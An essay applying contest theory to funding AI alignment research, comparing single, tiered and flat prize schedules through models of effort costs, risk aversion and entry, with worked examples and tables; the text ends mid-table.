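# Single, tiered and flat prizes for funding AI alignment research

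## What a prize schedule decides, and what alignment funders want to buy

A prize schedule is a rule, announced in advance, that sets how much money each place or achievement in a contest earns. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2014) uses "contest" to mean any arrangement in which people spend time, effort or money to compete for prizes. Economists have studied the choice of schedule since the 1980s. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, have faced the same choice since they began offering prizes in 2017.

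A funder with $100,000 for prizes could use one of three schedules. A winner-take-all schedule pays the whole sum to the best entry. A tiered schedule pays declining amounts to several entries, such as $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 to the top three. A flat schedule pays several entries the same amount, such as $10,000 to each of the ten best. The funder spends the same in each case, but the schedule affects who finds it worth entering and how hard they work.

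Suppose fifty people of equal ability compete for the same $100,000. Each can expect $2,000 on average under any of the three schedules, but their chance of winning anything varies considerably, and so does the prize spread, the difference in money between one place and the next. Real entrants are unequal, so imagine a favourite and a newcomer. The favourite has a 40% chance of coming first, 30% of coming second and 20% of coming third, and is nearly certain to make the top ten. The newcomer's chances of the top three places are 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, with a 10% chance of making the top ten. With these invented odds, the schedules compare as follows.

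| | One prize of $100,000 | $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 | Ten prizes of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning anything, fifty equal entrants | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Gain from moving up from second place to first | $100,000 | $30,000 | nothing |
| Favourite's expected winnings | $40,000 | $35,000 | just under $10,000 |
| Newcomer's expected winnings | $500 | $750 | $1,000 |

When the funder moves from one prize to ten, the favourite's expected winnings fall by about three quarters and the newcomer's double. The favourite may then decide that a salaried job pays better. The prize schedule also affects how hard entrants work. Someone safely inside the top ten of the flat contest has no financial reason to improve their entry further, while someone who seems to be thirtieth in the winner-take-all contest may see no reason to continue.

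### What the money can buy

Alignment has several definitions, and some of them conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common one that covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. It adds that scientists still do not know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so much research uses the narrower definition of ensuring that AI behaves as intended. Alignment work ranges from pure mathematics to essays, so a prize could buy very different things.

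A computer or a referee can score some of them, because a proof is right or wrong and an algorithm has a measurable error. The Alignment Research Center (ARC, 2026) announced such a contest in June. Entrants write a program that takes the internal weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and estimates the network's average output. The smallest error within a fixed computing allowance wins. Later rounds will carry at least $100,000, with one kind of prize for the best-performing program and another for ARC's favourite idea described in a technical report, so ARC is also paying for something the error score doesn't measure. Scoring also takes preparation. In its *Prize and challenge toolkit* (2026), the US General Services Administration, which advises federal agencies on running contests, estimates that preparing the data and scoring for an algorithm contest takes one to three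 months, while the contest itself takes one to three weeks.

A benchmark or dataset is a collection of tests or examples that other researchers use to measure or train AI systems. Quantity and coverage matter a lot for these collections, so a funder may well prefer ten decent ones on different failures to one excellent one on a single failure.

Judges have to read and argue about open-ended proposals, such as plans for keeping a very capable AI system under control, because nobody can compute a score for them. *Contest for better AGI safety plans*, a funding proposal for one such contest, suggested a tiered schedule with a long tail: $10,000 to $14,000 for first place, smaller second and third prizes, and $500 for each of ten honourable mentions. A funder can also pay for critique, meaning an argument that some existing plan or belief is wrong. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy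 AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, paid tiered prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 for essays on its views about AI. Two critiques can both be right about different mistakes, so the second-best may be worth nearly as much as the best, which is seldom true of programs for a single well-defined task.

### Two ways to win and two things to maximise

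In contest theory, effort is whatever an entrant gives up to improve an entry, including hours, computing bills and pay from other work. Entrants spend it before the judging and do not get it back if they lose. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) therefore treats a contest as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the winner gets the item.

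A funder has to specify what wins the money as well as how much there is. A rank prize rewards doing better than the other entrants, so the best of ten poor entries still wins. A threshold prize pays only if an entry meets a standard set in advance. Threshold prizes are often races, in which the first team to meet the standard wins and the competition ends. Innovation Waypoints' *Prize Program Design Reference Guide* contrasts races with contests that pick the best entry by a deadline. According to Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, races favour speed, while deadlines favour quality and novelty but make judging harder.

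The standard is hard to set. If it is too high, the contest may fail, and if it is too low, so many people enter that each tries less. *The Role of Participation in Innovation Contests* examines this trade-off for firms that do not know how able the potential entrants are. Either kind of prize fits any of the three schedules. A funder could offer $10,000 to each of the first ten teams to reach a target, which is a flat schedule of threshold prizes, or $100,000 to the best entry if it beats the existing method by some margin.

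A funder may be trying to maximise total effort, meaning the sum of all entrants' effort, or the best entry, meaning the expected quality of the top submission. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) illustrate the difference with a sales manager, who runs a contest to raise everyone's sales, and the manager of a research tournament, who may care only about the best solution. For the second manager, the losers' work is wasted, at least for the purposes of the contest.

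Suppose that under one prize schedule, two of ten entrants work 200 hours each and the other eight give up after 10 hours, while under another, all ten work 60 hours. The second schedule produces more work in total, 600 hours compared with 480, but the most serious attempt gets 140 fewer hours. A funder who wants a proof should probably choose the first schedule, while a funder who is collecting test questions and can use all of them should choose the second.

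Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, find a similar split in a formal model. The sponsor knows each registrant's ability, admits only the most able to a shortlist, and divides a fixed budget among them. To get the most effort from the single hardest worker, the sponsor should admit two people and offer one prize, because each additional rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and so the effort worth making. To get the most total effort, when each extra hour of work is as burdensome as the last, the sponsor should admit more people and pay equal prizes to everyone except the person who comes last. With twenty people on the shortlist and $100,000 to spend, that means nineteen prizes of about $5,260. If every place won a prize, an entrant could do nothing and still collect. Leaving more than one place unpaid would discourage work by making everyone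 less likely to win a prize.

Without the shortlist, but still with a constant cost per hour, a single prize is best for both goals, so funders with different goals may still want the same schedule. However, a single prize is not always the way to get the best entry. *Crowdsearch* (2023) reports a result by Ghosh and Kleinberg for people who choose only whether to take part, and not how hard to work. In that setting, a fixed number of equal prizes draws the most entrants and therefore the best submissions. The model fits a researcher who already has a finished paper to submit reasonably well, but it poorly describes someone deciding whether to spend six months on an open problem.

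The shortlist result also depends on the strong assumption that the sponsor can rank people by ability from their registration papers. A funder that could do this reliably for alignment researchers would have much less need of a prize, because it could give the money directly to the best of them.

### Prizes beside grants

A funder awarding grants reads proposals, picks people, and pays them before they do the work. The UK government's AI Security Institute and its partners fund alignment research this way. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the programme can also offer computing resources and expert advice.

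The usual argument for prizes is that funders need not predict who will succeed. Contracts and grants pay for promises about future work, so agencies rely on past performance when they choose, as GSA complains of the American government. With a prize, they pay only for success. Challenge Works makes the same point in economic terms, arguing that a grant-maker must guess which applicant is most capable, whereas a prize lets capable people select themselves. This argument seems right but incomplete, and it has some force in a young field where a good idea might come from a mathematician whom no alignment funder has heard of.

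But a prize only shifts the risk of failed research from the funder to the entrant, who also has to cover the costs in the meantime. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that briefly studied a very large alignment prize in 2022, counted this as a reason to consider high salaries instead. A salary buys nearly full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of optional work. The prize schedule determines how many entrants recover their costs. With a single prize, only the winner does, while a flat schedule with many winners is fairly close to a grant programme that pays after the work is done.

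Prizes can also attract more spending than they pay out. In one contest to build a lunar lander, teams together spent about ten times the purse. Challenge Works counts such spending as leverage, a benefit to the sponsor. But in summarizing a 1983 paper by the economist Brian Wright, it also describes the danger that racing teams duplicate one another's work, hide their intermediate findings, and may together spend more than the solution is worth. Whether the extra spending is useful or wasteful depends on whether the teams are trying different things. Challenge Works, whose business is prizes, concedes that robust evidence of their effects is scarce, and it reports wide agreement that prizes complement other kinds of funding rather than replace them.

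### Can a funder specify what it wants?

In July 2026, Oscar Delaney applied these arguments to AI in *AI safety prizes*. The essay argues that prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner, a valid solution is easy to verify, and publicity helps. It adds two reasons to use prizes now. If a funder's investments are growing fast, paying later is cheaper than paying now, and AI systems may be able to help with the judging by the time the prize is due. A reader replied that the first reason holds only if the funder expects better returns than the entrants do. If everyone's money doubles in a year, an entrant values £2 million next year no more than £1 million today, so the funder gains nothing by waiting. That objection looks sound to the extent that entrants can borrow or invest as the funder does. Most cannot, but then waiting is a hardship that the funder has to compensate them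 for somehow.

Delaney lists several drawbacks of prizes, among them that poor or cautious researchers cannot work for a year on the chance of winning, and that teams stop sharing results. Another is that if the target is badly worded, people will satisfy the wording and miss the purpose. A panel of experts can judge the purpose directly, but that takes up the experts' time, and entrants learn to write what the panel likes.

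The main difficulty with an alignment prize is wording its criteria. Delaney thinks a funder could describe in detail a device that verifies how a data centre is using its computers, but is pessimistic about doing the same for a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it. A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of paying for outcomes, similarly doubted that many alignment problems have a robust measure of success. The reader added that where one does exist, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem without a prize. The essay's author replied that trusted judges could apply a looser rubric, though they would need time to earn that trust.

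The doubt applies mostly to threshold prizes. A rank prize only needs judges who can tell a better entry from a worse one, which is hard, but easier than describing a finished solution. The doubt is also weaker for some parts of the field than for the field as a whole. ARC now thinks it can make progress on some of its core problems by improving scores on well-defined metrics, which is why it could write rules for its contest.

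Delaney also considers a single grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with a high degree of certainty that alignment is solved. The essay argues against relying on it because progress will probably come through many incremental improvements, most of which would go unrewarded if the only payment came at the end. Smaller prizes for partial results, or even for promising failures, would reward that work, and the funder could make publication a condition of payment. In 2022, Rethink Priorities had heard a related suggestion to run several $10 million contests instead of one $100 million contest, since theorists, machine-learning engineers, mathematicians and philosophers would each respond to a different call. The funder would then divide the money among research questions before deciding how to split each contest's share among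 the winning places.

How much the division of a prize matters depends on how much money motivates people. Replying to the copy of the essay posted under the name OscarD (2026), a reader called Austin argued that funders overrate the size of the pot and underrate the work of finding entrants, making it easy for them to take part and giving them quick feedback. As evidence, Austin said that a popular blog's book-review contest had turned up excellent writers, while some essay prizes with very large payouts had disappointed. These are one person's impressions of contests that differed in many ways besides money. Another reader answered that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

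## When a single first prize draws the most effort

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition. He proposed a ratio of three to one but never said what the prize-giver was trying to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answered the question for a sponsor who wants as much total effort as possible. Their answer depends mainly on how quickly work becomes more burdensome as an entrant does more of it.

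### The model

The sponsor has a fixed budget and announces a prize for each rank. Each entrant knows their own ability and how common each level of ability is, but not the ability of any particular rival. A more able entrant finds the same work easier. All entrants choose their effort at the same time. The one who makes the most effort takes first prize, the next takes second prize, and so on. As in any all-pay auction, the losers do not get their effort back.

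Two further assumptions are that entrants are risk-neutral, so they value a 10% chance of $100,000 the same as a guaranteed $10,000, and that luck plays no part in the ranking. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing how hard they work given what the others do, more able entrants work harder and the most able always wins.

An entrant's cost of effort is linear if every hour of work is as hard as the last, concave if each further hour is easier, and convex if each further hour is harder. Moldovanu and Sela prove that with linear or concave costs, a sponsor who wants to draw the most effort should put the whole budget into first prize, however ability varies among the entrants. With convex costs, several prizes may do better.

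The linear result is a little surprising, since many real contests split the prize money. Moldovanu and Sela mention the architectural competition to design the German pavilion at EXPO 2000, which had seven prizes ranging from DM 161,000 to DM 35,000. They also point out that if only the top student in an exam got an A and everyone else failed, most students would not bother to study.

A larger first prize gives everyone more reason to work, especially the ablest entrants, who are most likely to win it. A second prize encourages people of middling or low ability, who are more likely to come second than first. But the ablest entrants expect to come first, so for them a second prize mostly reduces what they would lose by coming second, and they work less. If each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last, this loss of work is always larger than the gain from less able entrants.

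### Ten entrants worked through

Yoon's *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2014) gives formulas for the size of these effects with any number of prizes, both for total effort and for the best entry. Suppose that n entrants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a unit of effort costs 1/a dollars for an entrant of ability a. Someone of ability 1 would put in up to one unit of effort for a guaranteed dollar, and someone of ability 0.5 up to half a unit.

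If the sponsor pays $1 to each of the top k entrants, total effort is k times the expected ability of the entrant just below them, at rank k + 1. The logic is that of an auction of k identical paintings, where the strongest losing bidder sets the price that the winners have to pay. With evenly spread abilities, the entrant at rank k + 1 has an expected ability of (n − k)/(n + 1). For ten entrants, a single $1 prize therefore produces 9/11 of a unit of effort, two $1 prizes produce 2 × 8/11 = 16/11, and three produce 3 × 7/11 = 21/11. The dollar on second place has added 7/11, and the dollar on third place 5/11. In general, a dollar on rank j adds

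j(n − j)/(n + 1) − (j − 1)(n − j + 1)/(n + 1) = (n + 1 − 2j)/(n + 1).

The effect on the best entry depends on how hard each person works. With ten entrants and one prize of $1, an entrant of ability a wins if all nine rivals are less able, which has probability a⁹. In equilibrium, if this entrant worked as hard as somebody slightly abler, the extra chance of winning, multiplied by a, would just equal the extra effort. Adding up these increments from ability zero gives an effort of 0.9a¹⁰. An entrant comes second if exactly one rival is abler, which has probability 9a⁸(1 − a), and the same steps show that a dollar on second place adds 8a⁹ − 8.1a¹⁰ to effort.

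With ten entrants, a dollar on first place adds an average of 0.45 to the best entry, while a dollar on second place adds 0.16. For the ablest entrant, the tenth power of ability averages 1/2 and the ninth power averages 10/19, so the two values are 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 and 8 × 10/19 − 8.1 × 1/2 = 0.16. Summing the same two expressions over all ten entrants gives expected totals of 0.82 and 0.64, which agree with the formula for total effort.

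| One dollar added to | Total effort, ten entrants | Best entry, ten entrants |
|---|---|---|
| First prize | +0.82 | +0.45 |
| Second prize | +0.64 | +0.16 |
| Third prize | +0.45 | +0.02 |
| Fourth prize | +0.27 | −0.05 |

Adding a dollar to the prize for sixth place or lower reduces total effort, even if no other prize is cut to fund it, because it makes losing more comfortable. For the best entry, the extra dollar starts to do harm at fourth place.

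If the sponsor splits the budget 70/30 between first and second place, total effort is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.76, or 93% of what a single prize would produce. The best entry is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.36, or 81% of its single-prize level. With a $100,000 budget, the ablest possible entrant does $90,000 worth of work for a single prize and $60,000 worth under the split, while an entrant of median ability does $176 worth for a single prize and $586 worth under the split. Entrants with ability below 8/9, on average about nine of the ten, work harder for a dollar of second prize than for a dollar of first prize. Total effort still falls because the top entrant does more than half of all the work under a single prize.

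Splitting the prize reduces total effort by less when there are more entrants. With n entrants, a 70/30 split reduces it by 0.6/(n − 1) of the single-prize total, or 15% with five entrants, 7% with ten, 3% with twenty and about 1% with fifty. In a large field, the two most able entrants are nearly equal in ability, so the sponsor loses little effort by paying both.

Splitting the prize still lowers the best entry when there are many entrants. In *Large All-Pay Auctions with IPV Bidders*, Murto and Välimäki (2017) show that as the number of entrants grows without limit and the number of prizes stays fixed, total effort stops depending on how the money is divided, but the best entry still does. A dollar on first place adds 1/2 to the best entry, a dollar on second place 1/4, a dollar on third 1/8, and so on, for any smooth distribution of ability with a fixed upper limit. In the evenly spread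 example, a 70/30 split therefore never keeps more than about 85% of the best entry under a single prize, however many people enter.

The same formulas apply to the three ways of spending $100,000 introduced earlier. Here the fifty entrants have evenly spread abilities and linear costs.

| Schedule, fifty entrants | Total effort | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| One prize of $100,000 | 100% | 100% |
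| $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 | 98% | 76% |
| Ten prizes of $10,000 | 82% | 16% |

A funder who can use everybody's work loses almost nothing by choosing the tiered schedule, which could easily be worth it for reasons this model leaves out, such as entrants' risk aversion. Ten equal prizes are a terrible choice for a funder who needs one very good proof, because nobody will do much more than $10,000 worth of work for a $10,000 prize.

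### When each hour costs more than the last

The economist Avinash Dixit used to end a game theory course by offering $20 to the student who kept clapping the longest. Moldovanu and Sela tell this story in a footnote and joke that they recommend several prizes because their own tests showed the pain of clapping to be highly convex.

With convex costs, each extra hour of work is harder than the last. The ablest entrants already work so much that another hour would be very hard, while the middling ones have hardly started and can add hours easily. Moving a dollar from first prize to second still discourages the leaders and encourages the rest, but the leaders cut only a few hours because each hour dropped is a large relief, while the rest add many because each hour added is a small burden. Moldovanu and Sela's exact condition for adding a second prize takes the change in the total burden each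 entrant will accept and weights it by how much effort a little more burden would produce at their current level of work. If the gains outweigh the losses on that measure, two prizes draw more total effort than one.

In Moldovanu and Sela's example, three people compete, the least able possible entrant has twice the costs of the most able, and cost rises with the square of effort. The best division is then about 63% for first place and 37% for second. Keeping the weaker entrants out does not give the sponsor the same benefit as encouraging them with a second prize. When they add an entry fee to the example, the best fee with a single prize is zero, and two prizes without a fee do better still.

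Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, gave the first method for calculating the best prize schedule for any number of entrants with private ability and convex costs, and a test for when a single prize remains best. When cost rises with the square of effort and abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single prize draws the most total effort with up to four entrants. With five, an 80/20 split draws the most. If cost rises more slowly, so that doubling effort multiplies it by about 2.4, a single prize is best with up to eight entrants. The table extends Zhang's solutions to larger contests.

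| Entrants | Linear cost | Doubling effort costs 2.4 times as much | Doubling effort costs 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One prize | One prize | One prize |
| 5 | One prize | One prize | 80%, 20% |
| 6 | One prize | One prize | 67%, 27%, 7% |
| 10 | One prize | 80%, 18%, 2% | 40%, 27%, 17%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 0.5% |
| 50 | One prize | 43 prizes, the largest 16% | 47 prizes, the largest 8% |

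A small contest can do best with a single prize even when each extra hour of work is much harder than the last, because a few rivals don't create enough competition to push the leaders into their hardest hours. As the field grows, the leaders reach those hours, and the sponsor gets more effort by splitting the prize money to spread the work among more people.

With squared costs, the best schedule of shared prizes draws about 15% more total effort than a single prize when there are ten entrants, and more than twice as much when there are fifty. But the best entry gets only 72% of the effort it would get under a single prize in the ten-person contest, and 36% in the fifty-person contest. Zhang's schedules are for a sponsor who wants total effort, and using them to look for one outstanding result would be a bad mistake.

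With squared costs, Zhang recommends one prize for three people where Moldovanu and Sela's example recommends two, because Zhang's entrants are more unequal. Moldovanu and Sela's least able entrant is half as able as their best, while Zhang's range includes people for whom any effort is prohibitively hard. Zhang proves that, with squared costs and evenly spread abilities, widening the spread favours a single prize. For raising total effort, a single prize therefore suits an open call that attracts both experienced researchers and complete beginners better than a contest among ten researchers of similar standing.

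### Rivals who know they are equal

At the far end of that range, all entrants are equally able and know it. Each entrant's effort then has to be unpredictable, because a rival who could predict it could do slightly more and win. Competition raises effort until entrants, on average, put in work worth as much as they expect to win.

When costs are linear, any division of the budget produces the same total effort, provided that last place gets nothing. Barut and Kovenock proved this in 1998, and Moldovanu and Sela describe the result. With $100,000 and ten entrants, the sponsor gets $100,000 worth of work whether it offers one prize, three unequal ones or nine equal ones.

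Although the schedules tie, a single prize is better for a funder who wants the best entry. With a single prize, the hardest worker of the ten does about $53,000 worth of work on average. With nine equal prizes of $11,111, nobody does more than $11,111 worth, because even a certain win would not repay more work than that.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that more unequal prizes always discourage effort when entrants are equal and have convex costs, meaning that each extra hour of work is more costly than the last. The best schedule for total effort pays everyone the same except the person who comes last, who gets nothing. Under either this schedule or a single prize, the entrants' combined cost of effort equals the prize budget. But a single prize leads one or two entrants to do a great deal and most to do almost nothing, so the same combined cost produces less work.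 With ten entrants, nine equal prizes lead nearly everyone to do a similar, moderate amount. If costs rise with the square of effort, the nine prizes draw about 70% more total effort than the single one, but no entrant does even half of what the top entrant does on average for the single prize.

Liu and colleagues also recommend a single first prize for a shortlist of unequal entrants with linear costs. When very many people register, the shortlist that maximizes total effort includes at most about 32% of them. So the case for nearly equal prizes seems to depend on how evenly matched the entrants are, whether from the start or through the sponsor's intervention.

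A funder rarely knows the exact shape of entrants' costs. In *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, Ryvkin and Wu (2026) consider a sponsor who knows only that equal entrants have convex costs and that their average productivity exceeds some minimum. The schedule with the best guaranteed result still gives equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed participant. This also holds if entrants mind missing a prize somewhat more than they enjoy winning one. If they mind it much more, the sponsor should give the last-placed participant something too, even though some people will still stay out.

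Fang and colleagues also find that adding contestants discourages effort, whereas Zhang concludes that a sponsor should always admit as many as possible. Zhang attributes most findings that favour smaller contests to limits on how sponsors can set the prizes. If the sponsor can redivide the budget to suit a larger field, extra entrants do not reduce total effort, although each person does less. In practice, a funder has to announce the prizes before knowing how many people will enter. It could instead announce a rule, such as one prize for fewer than five entries and several for five or more. That would make it harder for entrants to judge what the contest is worth, an effect the theory does not include.

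### Contests with hundreds of entrants

Olszewski and Siegel (2015), in *Effort-Maximizing Contests*, study contests with so many entrants and prizes that each entrant's rank is almost predictable. This lets them drop the assumption that entrants look alike to the sponsor beforehand, and their results hold whether or not entrants know one another's ability. If extra work gets no harder as an entrant does more (linear or concave costs), total effort is highest when the sponsor pays only prizes of the largest permitted size, and the number of prizes falls towards one as that limit rises. If extra work gets harder (convex costs), the sponsor should pay many prizes of different sizes, and nearly everyone should get one if the first bit of work is almost no burden.

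In their solution for squared costs, when abilities are evenly spread and there is no tight limit on the largest prize, somebody who does better than a fraction z of the field should receive 4z³ times the average prize. If $100,000 is divided among a thousand entrants, the average prize is $100, so the winner gets about $400 and the person in the middle about $50. It is hard to imagine these prizes attracting anyone to alignment research. The schedule is correct for the model, in which a person can do five minutes' work and submit it, but a research contest requires days of reading before there is anything to submit. An entrant who has to do that reading first may well ignore a $50 prize.

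*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) reaches a different result for a very large field of identical entrants with convex costs. If the sponsor can observe effort well enough, it gets the most total effort by setting a standard and drawing equal prizes at random among everyone who meets it. With ten prizes of $10,000 and fifty people meeting the standard, each has a one-in-five chance, so a risk-neutral entrant would do up to $2,000 worth of work to qualify. The lottery keeps a few people from racing far ahead and attracts others who would have stayed out of a strict ranking. When luck has a larger effect on measured performance, it is again better to pay the top performers. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, already uses such a lottery for one class of grants, but it does so because it has trouble ranking proposals of similar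 quality.

All of these schedules are meant to maximize total effort. When the goal is instead the best single entry, Yoon shows that one prize is optimal if effort costs are linear or concave, and that more than one may be optimal if they are convex. Olszewski and Siegel find that in large contests the sponsor should offer a few prizes, each as large as possible, whatever the shape of the cost curve. The two results are compatible, and together they make the funder's aim a better guide to splitting the money than the cost curve. A funder who cares only about the top result should give the money to one or very few entrants, while a funder who cares about everyone's work needs to know something about entrants' effort costs.

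### What a researcher's hours cost

These papers assume a cost curve and do not measure one for researchers, so the following is a judgement about which curve is plausible. A researcher with a full-time job who enters an alignment contest in the evenings may give up almost nothing in the first ten hours, since many people would spend them on an interesting problem anyway. After that, the work displaces rest and time with family, and at thirty hours a week on top of a job it becomes very unpleasant. This is a steeply convex cost. If a funder wants total effort from fifty such people, perhaps to collect test cases, it should divide the money widely.

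However, the cost curve may rise steeply, jump, and then flatten out. A researcher who takes three months' unpaid leave, for example, bears a large cost all at once, but can then spend weekday hours on the contest at fairly little extra cost. *Choosing your own luck* points out, in discussing Fang and colleagues' model, that neither a single prize nor equal prizes for all but the last need be best for a curve like this. A prize large enough to justify the leave could produce far more work than several that are each slightly too small, even if the smaller ones would be better for everybody who stays in their job.

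A full-time team's costs are closer to linear, because it pays salaries and computing bills at steady rates. Its twentieth week costs about as much as its tenth. If the team also has to spend its first month learning the field and building tools, later progress is cheaper than early progress, so the cost curve is concave at the start. Linear and concave costs both favour a single large prize.

Sponsors rank entries by their quality and cannot see the hours spent on them. If halving a program's error takes a week and halving it again takes a month, the team faces a convex cost of improvement even if every hour costs it the same. This seems likely in contests with a numerical score, such as ARC's, where the easy gains tend to come first. A proof may be the opposite, because months of work can leave nothing worth submitting until the last step makes all of it valuable. The relevant cost for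 the funder is therefore the cost of producing whatever it intends to use, which could be convex in one contest and concave in another for the same team.

None of these models fits a contest that attracts both evening researchers and full-time teams well, because in the models people differ in ability but all have cost curves of the same shape. A single prize would probably draw the most effort from the teams. It would lose some of the evening researchers' work, but perhaps not their first ten hours, which many of them would put in anyway because the problem interests them.

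## How risk and the cost of entering decide who takes part

Most people would rather have $10,000 for certain than a 10% chance of $100,000, although the two are worth the same on average. Economists call this preference risk aversion. Moldovanu and Sela leave it out of their case for a single prize. They also assume that everyone competes, but a researcher who dislikes the gamble may not enter.

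### What a chance at a prize is worth

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed payment that a person values as much as the gamble. To calculate it, economists give each sum of money a utility, a number for how much the person values it. For a risk-averse person, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Textbooks often use the square root of the sum as its utility. For someone with no other money, $10,000 then has a utility of 100 and $100,000 has a utility of about 316, so ten times the money gives only about three times the utility.

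Suppose ten equally good entrants compete for a single prize of $100,000, and each entrant's utility is the square root of their winnings. Each has a 10% chance of a utility of 316, which averages 31.6, the utility of $1,000. An entrant would therefore value a place in the contest the same as a sure $1,000, even though the average winnings are $10,000. If the money is split into two equal prizes, each entrant has a 20% chance of $50,000, and a place is worth the same as a sure $2,000. With five equal prizes, a place is worth $5,000.

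Savings or a salary weaken the effect, because a person who already has money is less hurt by winning nothing.

| Certainty equivalent, ten equal entrants | No other money | $5,000 of savings | $50,000 of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $100,000 | $1,000 | $4,200 | $7,600 |
| Two prizes of $50,000 | $2,000 | $5,700 | $8,600 |
| $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 | $2,700 | $6,200 | $8,800 |
| Five prizes of $20,000 | $5,000 | $8,100 | $9,600 |

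Ten equal prizes would be worth the full $10,000 to all ten, but then nobody has any reason to try.

Savings do not help with loss aversion, which means minding a loss more than enjoying an equal gain. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, cite a review of more than a hundred experiments in which people minded losses about twice as much on average. In a later model, Ryvkin and Wu assume that entrants compare whatever they win with what they might have won. If the losers get nothing, a chance P of winning a prize d is then worth

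[P − θP(1 − P)] × d,

where θ measures the strength of loss aversion. For a person with the average dislike of losses who gives these feelings as much weight as the money itself, θ is 1 and the formula shrinks to P² × d. That gives $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000 for one, two and five prizes, exactly as before, but now the figures are the same for rich and poor. At θ = 1.5, a 10% chance of $100,000 is worth minus $3,500, so the person would stay out of the contest even if entering took no work. It is hard to say what θ is for researchers, who have at least chosen a career full of rejections.

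### Who stays out

Akerlof and Holden (2010) give the condition for entering a tournament in *The nature of tournaments*. Equal entrants are equally likely to finish in any place, so the average utility of the prizes, minus the disutility of the effort, must be at least the utility of the person's best alternative. In money terms, a month of unpaid work is worth it only if the certainty equivalent of the prizes exceeds the smallest sure payment for which the person would do it.

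Three hypothetical researchers are equally able, and each would do the month of work for a guaranteed $4,500. One has no other money, one has $5,000 and one has $50,000. Only the richest enters for a single prize. The one with $5,000 also enters if the funder offers two equal prizes or the 60/30/10 split. The one with no other money does not enter until the funder offers five equal prizes.

An independent researcher between grants may be close to the first of these cases. Salaried staff are usually closer to the last, and if their employer lets them work on the entry during office hours, they bear almost no risk and any prize schedule will suit them. A student has few savings but may also have no well-paid alternative for the summer, so a smaller certainty equivalent could be enough to persuade them to enter.

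People in poorer countries may find the prize worth competing for but be unable to cover the upfront costs. Someone with $1,000 of savings who would do the month's work for $1,000 values the 10% chance of $100,000 at about $2,600, and should enter. They would prefer the prize to be divided more widely, but would enter anyway. However, some costs are the same everywhere, such as a $2,000 computing bill due before the judging. Someone who cannot borrow the $2,000 cannot enter under any schedule that pays only at the end.

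Flat schedules drive away a different group, the strong entrants. Anyone who would want $12,000 for the month has no reason to enter any contest in the table unless they think they are better than the other nine entrants. The favourite described earlier, who has a 40% chance of coming first, rightly thinks so. With $50,000 of savings, this person values the single prize and the 60/30/10 split almost equally, at about $33,500, and ten equal prizes at just under $10,000. With no savings, the favourite prefers the split, which is worth $28,900 against $16,000 for the single prize. So a funder who moves from one prize to three declining ones probably loses few strong people, but one who moves to ten equal prizes may lose many.

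### The best schedule for people who dislike risk

Getting people to enter is a separate task from getting them to work. Economists usually study the second with a model in which everyone is equally able and the result is effort plus luck. In *The winner-take-all principle in small tournaments* (1998), Krishna and Morgan assumed that luck is symmetric and more often small than large. According to Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang in *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), they proved that a single prize draws the most effort when there are at most four risk-neutral entrants or at most three risk-averse ones.

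The limit is three because a second prize gives entrants in a field of three no reason to work harder, however much they dislike risk. A little more effort raises an entrant's chance of coming first and lowers their chance of coming last by the same amount. Their chance of coming second stays the same, because the extra effort is as likely to move them from third to second as from second to first. In a field of four or more, extra effort can also raise the chance of coming second, and a risk-averse entrant may value the first dollars of a second prize far more than the last dollars of a first prize.

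Akerlof and Holden point out that Krishna and Morgan's model has no entry condition. The theorem describes how hard three people work once they are competing, so a funder who followed it could get only one entrant.

In *Designing Optimal Sales Contests* (2001), Kalra and Shi study both larger fields and the entry problem, with risk-averse salespeople competing for bonuses. They find that when luck follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, the firm should pay at most half the contestants. It should pay more of them, with smaller gaps between the places, when the contestants are more risk-averse or more numerous. If the contestants are indifferent to risk, it should pay only the winner. Declining prizes work better than equal ones, because equal prizes give the person who only just qualifies the same amount as each person ranked above.

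In this setting, the best prize schedule for ten entrants with square-root utility and no other money gives 49% to first place, 30% to second, 15% to third, 5% to fourth and just under 1% to fifth. A little extra effort raises the chances of finishing in these places in the ratio 9 : 7 : 5 : 3 : 1 and lowers the chances of finishing in the other five. Under the best schedule, the last dollar on each prize adds the same incentive, which with square-root utility requires prizes proportional to the squares of those numbers.

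The next table uses the same ratios to compare simpler schedules. It shows how much an entrant gains from working slightly harder, with the single prize set at 100 in each column.

| Reward for a little extra effort, ten equal entrants | No other money | $5,000 of savings | $50,000 of savings | Indifferent to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prize of $100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two prizes of $50,000 | 126 | 115 | 101 | 89 |
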